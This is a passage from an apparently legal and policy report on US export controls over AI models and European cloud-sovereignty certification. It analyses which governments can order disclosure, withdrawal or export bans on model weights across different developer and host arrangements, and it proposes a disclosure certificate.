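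Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The firm advises companies to check whether they also reach the models through managed services or other platforms. Using Fable through a data centre in Frankfurt rather than Ohio would not have preserved a European company's access.

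Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Those firms' foreign employees could also use it, but the exemption didn't cover Fable 5. Fable models are publicly available again, but the episode is hard for European buyers to forget. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, lists restrictions on access to some technologies among the reasons for Europe's growing concern about dependence.

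The order's legal basis is doubtful. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user likewise receives only answers and never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program isn't an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court.

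The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to model weights is probably a release of technology. The American government therefore has a stronger legal basis for stopping a developer from sending weights to a European host than for stopping the developer from answering European users.

### Four combinations of developer and host

The table applies these rules and the disclosure laws described earlier to four arrangements. Its entries are analysis, because no court appears to have ruled on an order for model weights.

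| Arrangement | Who can be ordered to disclose the weights | Who can be ordered to stop the service | Who can be ordered not to export the weights | What the certificate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer, SecNumCloud host | Developer, by American courts; host, by French courts | Developer, by the US government; host, by French authorities | Developer, by the US government | American authorities have to go to the developer |
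| European developer, American-owned host with a C5 report | Host's parent, by American courts; developer and host, by European courts | Host's parent, by the US government; developer and host, by European authorities | Developer, by its own government | Developer can find out about the risk |
| European developer, SecNumCloud host | Developer and host, by European courts | Developer and host, by European authorities | Developer, by its own government | American authorities lose the host as a route |
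| American model, European operator on a SecNumCloud host | American developer, by American courts; operator and host, by European courts | American developer, by the US government; operator and host, by European authorities | American developer, by the US government | Users' data are better protected, but the weights aren't |

#### An American developer on a SecNumCloud host

An American court can order an American developer to produce the weights without relying on the CLOUD Act, because they are the developer's own property. The developer will normally have another copy in the United States. SecNumCloud qualification prevents American agencies from quietly going to the host instead, which they could try if the host were American.

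A French judge can order a qualified French host to hand over data or give investigators access to its machines. A developer whose weights had never left the United States would therefore be exposed to more authorities after moving them to such a host.

European users don't gain much either. If the developer can read what they type into the model, an American court can obtain it from the developer. The developer can't solve this by having its own service qualified, because it would fail the ownership rules.

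There seems to be no public example of an American laboratory placing closed weights with a SecNumCloud host. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in July to use some of the computing infrastructure that the French AI developer Mistral is building in Europe. That deal, worth several billion dollars, is partly similar because it puts an American company on European-owned machines, but European ownership alone doesn't make a service SecNumCloud-qualified.

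#### A European developer on an American-owned host

American courts mostly can't reach a European developer with little business in the United States, but they can reach its host's American parent company. Investigators would still need a legal reason to demand weights, which are rarely evidence of a crime. They might have one if they suspected the developer of stealing an American company's technology.

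Losing the service is probably the bigger danger. If the US government imposed sanctions on the developer, the host would have to cut it off, much as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his email account. The developer could take a copy of its weights elsewhere, but it would have to find enough accelerators quickly.

The developer would learn from a C5:2026 report that American law binds the host's parent company, and whether the host can decrypt stored files. The developer's own users wouldn't necessarily learn any of this.

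Mistral offers its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In July 2026 the two companies announced a closer alliance and promised "sovereign" AI for the most sensitive organisations, even in a disconnected mode. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, objects that the offer doesn't meet France's precise legal definition of the word. French ministries therefore couldn't use it for data that require SecNumCloud. Disconnection would still keep Microsoft away from the data, much as it keeps Google away from data at S3NS.

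#### A European developer on a SecNumCloud host

In September 2026, Mistral and the French cloud provider Numspot announced an AI service that Numspot manages on its own cloud. The service is meant for public bodies and regulated industries (LeMagIT, *PaaS IA souveraine*, 2026). Numspot's infrastructure is already qualified, but the AI service needs its own evaluation. Boero (2026) reports in *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle* that the partners have started the process. Numspot's founders include Bouygues Telecom and Dassault Systèmes, so both the developer and the host are French.

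This arrangement gives American courts the fewest ways to reach the weights, but the qualification covers a service, not every copy of the model. Mistral's models have long been available on Azure too. If the same closed model is on both clouds, American investigators can go to Microsoft instead of Numspot. The French service would still protect what a ministry types into the model, which is probably what the ministry cares about most.

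Secrecy of the weights doesn't matter for Mistral's open models because anyone can download them. An open model also makes the service harder to stop, since Numspot could keep running its copy even if Mistral went bankrupt or was bought by a foreign company.

#### An American model with a European operator

A European operator can offer an American model in two ways. It can forward each prompt to the developer's servers, in which case its certificate covers little more than the relay, or it can obtain the weights and run the model itself, as S3NS does with Google's cloud software. Clever Cloud, a Nantes provider seeking SecNumCloud qualification, has opened its AI service to American models, according to *On ne rend pas un pays souverain en lui livrant une boîte* (Belfiore, 2026). Customers of such a service should ask which method it uses for each model.

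American software companies already let European operators run their products. *Cloud de confiance* (Ducellier, 2026) reports that Thales will run ServiceNow's software on its SecNumCloud infrastructure. Google's head of sovereign offers has acknowledged that Google remains subject to American law, so the company has Thales operate the cloud. *« Nous devons respecter les lois américaines »* (Bada, 2026) puts the extra cost at 15 to 20%.

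An AI developer may be less willing to do this, because its weights are most of what it has to sell and the operator's staff might be able to copy them. If it agreed, American courts could still obtain the developer's own copy of the weights. The users would benefit more, because the developer would no longer receive their prompts.

If the US government then ordered the developer to stop supplying the model, the operator would get no new versions. The copy in France could keep working unless the developer had built in a licence check. It is less clear whether the operator could lawfully use it. The June letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and Commerce treated remote access as a release. On that view, the operator might need an American licence to serve its French users. A French court would be unlikely to enforce that requirement, but an operator that ignored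 it could lose its supply of American chips.

### Can a host be autonomous with American accelerators?

The rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule also created a new way for American law to reach European hosts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to data centres anywhere in the world that give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries significant computing power. If a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips, its owner or operator must obtain the licence. Providers that already had such customers got 90 days to comply.

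Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance. NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer if the chips are newer. A host can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between connected data centres. BIS also kept its authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so making them in Taiwan doesn't exempt them.

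Suppose a SecNumCloud-qualified host in Lyon rents 1,000 H100s to the European subsidiary of a Chinese company. The host has French owners and staff, and no involvement from Google or Microsoft, but it still needs an American licence. Its application would presumably have to identify the customer. Section 19.6 of SecNumCloud doesn't prevent this, because it wasn't written to free the host from conditions on its hardware.

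American officials can't easily force a host with no American presence to comply, but they can refuse it further chips. The new rule also adds licence requirements for chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion. None is in the EU, so European hosts can still buy chips, but the American government could change that.

#### Applying SecNumCloud's operating autonomy to chips

ANSSI doesn't appear to have said publicly how its rule on operating autonomy applies to accelerators, so the following is analysis.

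On a narrow reading, the rule doesn't apply, because a chip maker only sells a product and doesn't help run the service. On a broader reading, the host needs its own skills or at least two alternative suppliers. It could name AMD and another American chip company as alternatives to NVIDIA, but that would give little protection against the US government, because the same export ban could stop all three.

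Autonomy is more realistic for a model that is already running. Chips don't stop working when their maker is banned from selling more. If a host has 1,000 accelerators and 5% fail each year, it still has about 860 after three years, probably enough to keep serving the same model to a similar number of users. Security is a bigger problem, because the host would stop getting firmware updates. Confidential computing can also depend on the chip maker's online services to check that a chip is genuine, so a host that uses it should find out whether those checks work offline.

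Training the next frontier model is different, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of new accelerators can't rely on its old stock. La Clé Publique points out that even Mistral, which has just raised €3 billion, depends on an American supplier for its critical chips. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out plans for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, so the company's need for chips will grow.

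France is also funding a consortium of Cloud Temple, Thales, Bull, Vates and the research organisation CEA to build a French cloud and AI service for sensitive data by the end of 2028. *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance* (Loupia, 2026) puts the grant at €20 million. That may pay for useful software but is far too little to replace American accelerators.

### What CADA does about AI services

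Part of the case for CADA is Europe's need for AI computing. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the impact assessment found that Europe lacks computing capacity and depends on non-EU providers for cloud and AI computing services. But the Act's sovereignty levels grade cloud services and have no separate grade for the models that run on them. The ban on using data from the service to train non-EU companies' AI systems protects what users put into a model, but not the model's weights.

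The rules on foreign software could fill part of this gap if a model counts as software. At levels 2 and 3, the operator would need an audit of the code and a plan for replacing the model. The plan is feasible because a company can switch models if it retests its applications, but the audit is much harder because nobody can read through a trillion numbers and rule out hidden behaviour. At level 4, an American model would fail because a non-EU company controls its development. The Commission should clarify whether a model counts as software before public bodies start buying AI services under the Act. Otherwise, a service could reach the highest level while running a model that the US government can withdraw.

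### What a certificate for weights would have to disclose

None of the schemes covers the developer, the host and the chip supplier together. The proposal below for a certificate that would cover all three is this report's own analysis and doesn't come from any of the agencies or authors discussed here.

| Question | What existing schemes cover | What the certificate would add |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys and can read the weights? | C5: whether the host can decrypt customers' data | The developer, any operator with a licence, and access while the model is running |
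| Whose law binds each company? | C5:2026: the host and its parents; SecNumCloud: the host's remaining risks, on request | The developer, the operator and the main suppliers, including export rules |
| Who can halt the service? | C3A: yearly test of disconnection from non-EU systems | Power to end a licence, stop updates or block chip checks, and how long the service would survive each |
| Where are the other copies? | Nothing | Every country and type of host with a copy |

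The certificate for an American model that a French operator runs on a SecNumCloud host might state that the operator holds the keys to its copy, and that American law binds the developer and the chip maker. French authorities can halt the service, the US government can block new versions, and other copies are in American data centres. A ministry could see from this that its prompts are fairly safe but that it could lose access to new versions.

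The certificate should also mention arrangements for a change of owner. Belfiore reports that Clever Cloud has written a clause that gives a European public body access to its technical resources if the company comes under non-European control. For a customer that has no other host with enough accelerators, this access could be more useful than the right to leave under SecNumCloud, provided the public body has people who can run the service.

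Auditors could check the encryption keys and the copies of the weights reasonably well. The legal answers would be less certain, because lawyers disagree so much about what a parent company controls. The list of copies could help thieves, so the auditor should see the full list and customers should see only the countries. A certificate can't show whether one of the companies has already received a secret order.

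Disclosure seems more sensible than an immunity requirement for now. If immunity had to cover the chips, probably no frontier model would pass, so customers would learn nothing about how services differ.

### Could immunity obstruct legitimate oversight?

A foreign government may have a good reason to stop a model, although foreign orders have so far appeared here only as a threat. Suppose an American developer discovers that its model helps users attack power grids, and the US government orders it to withdraw the model everywhere. If a European operator has its own copy on a host immune to US orders, that copy keeps running, and the better SecNumCloud works, the harder it is for American authorities to shut the copy down.

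This objection is serious because a dangerous model can cause harm much faster than a court can process a request for documents. Anthropic opposed the June order but still thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

But the June order also illustrates the case for immunity. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, the government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people for little benefit. European customers had no vote and no obvious way to appeal. A European copy would have let some of them keep using the model while the government and Anthropic argued.

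A host that is immune from American orders is still subject to European law. French courts and investigators can give orders to a qualified host in France, and authorities in other member states can demand electronic evidence from it under the e-evidence regulation. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model. American authorities that want to stop a European copy can give their evidence to these European authorities and ask them to act.

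The remaining problem is speed. A treaty request can take months, and European officials may hesitate to switch off a service that hospitals and ministries use, especially if the evidence is secret. An emergency procedure would help more than weakening the immunity rules. The operator could name the European authority that can order a halt, keep a contact available at all hours, and test how quickly it can shut the model down. European authorities would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, and might need access to the model to test it themselves.
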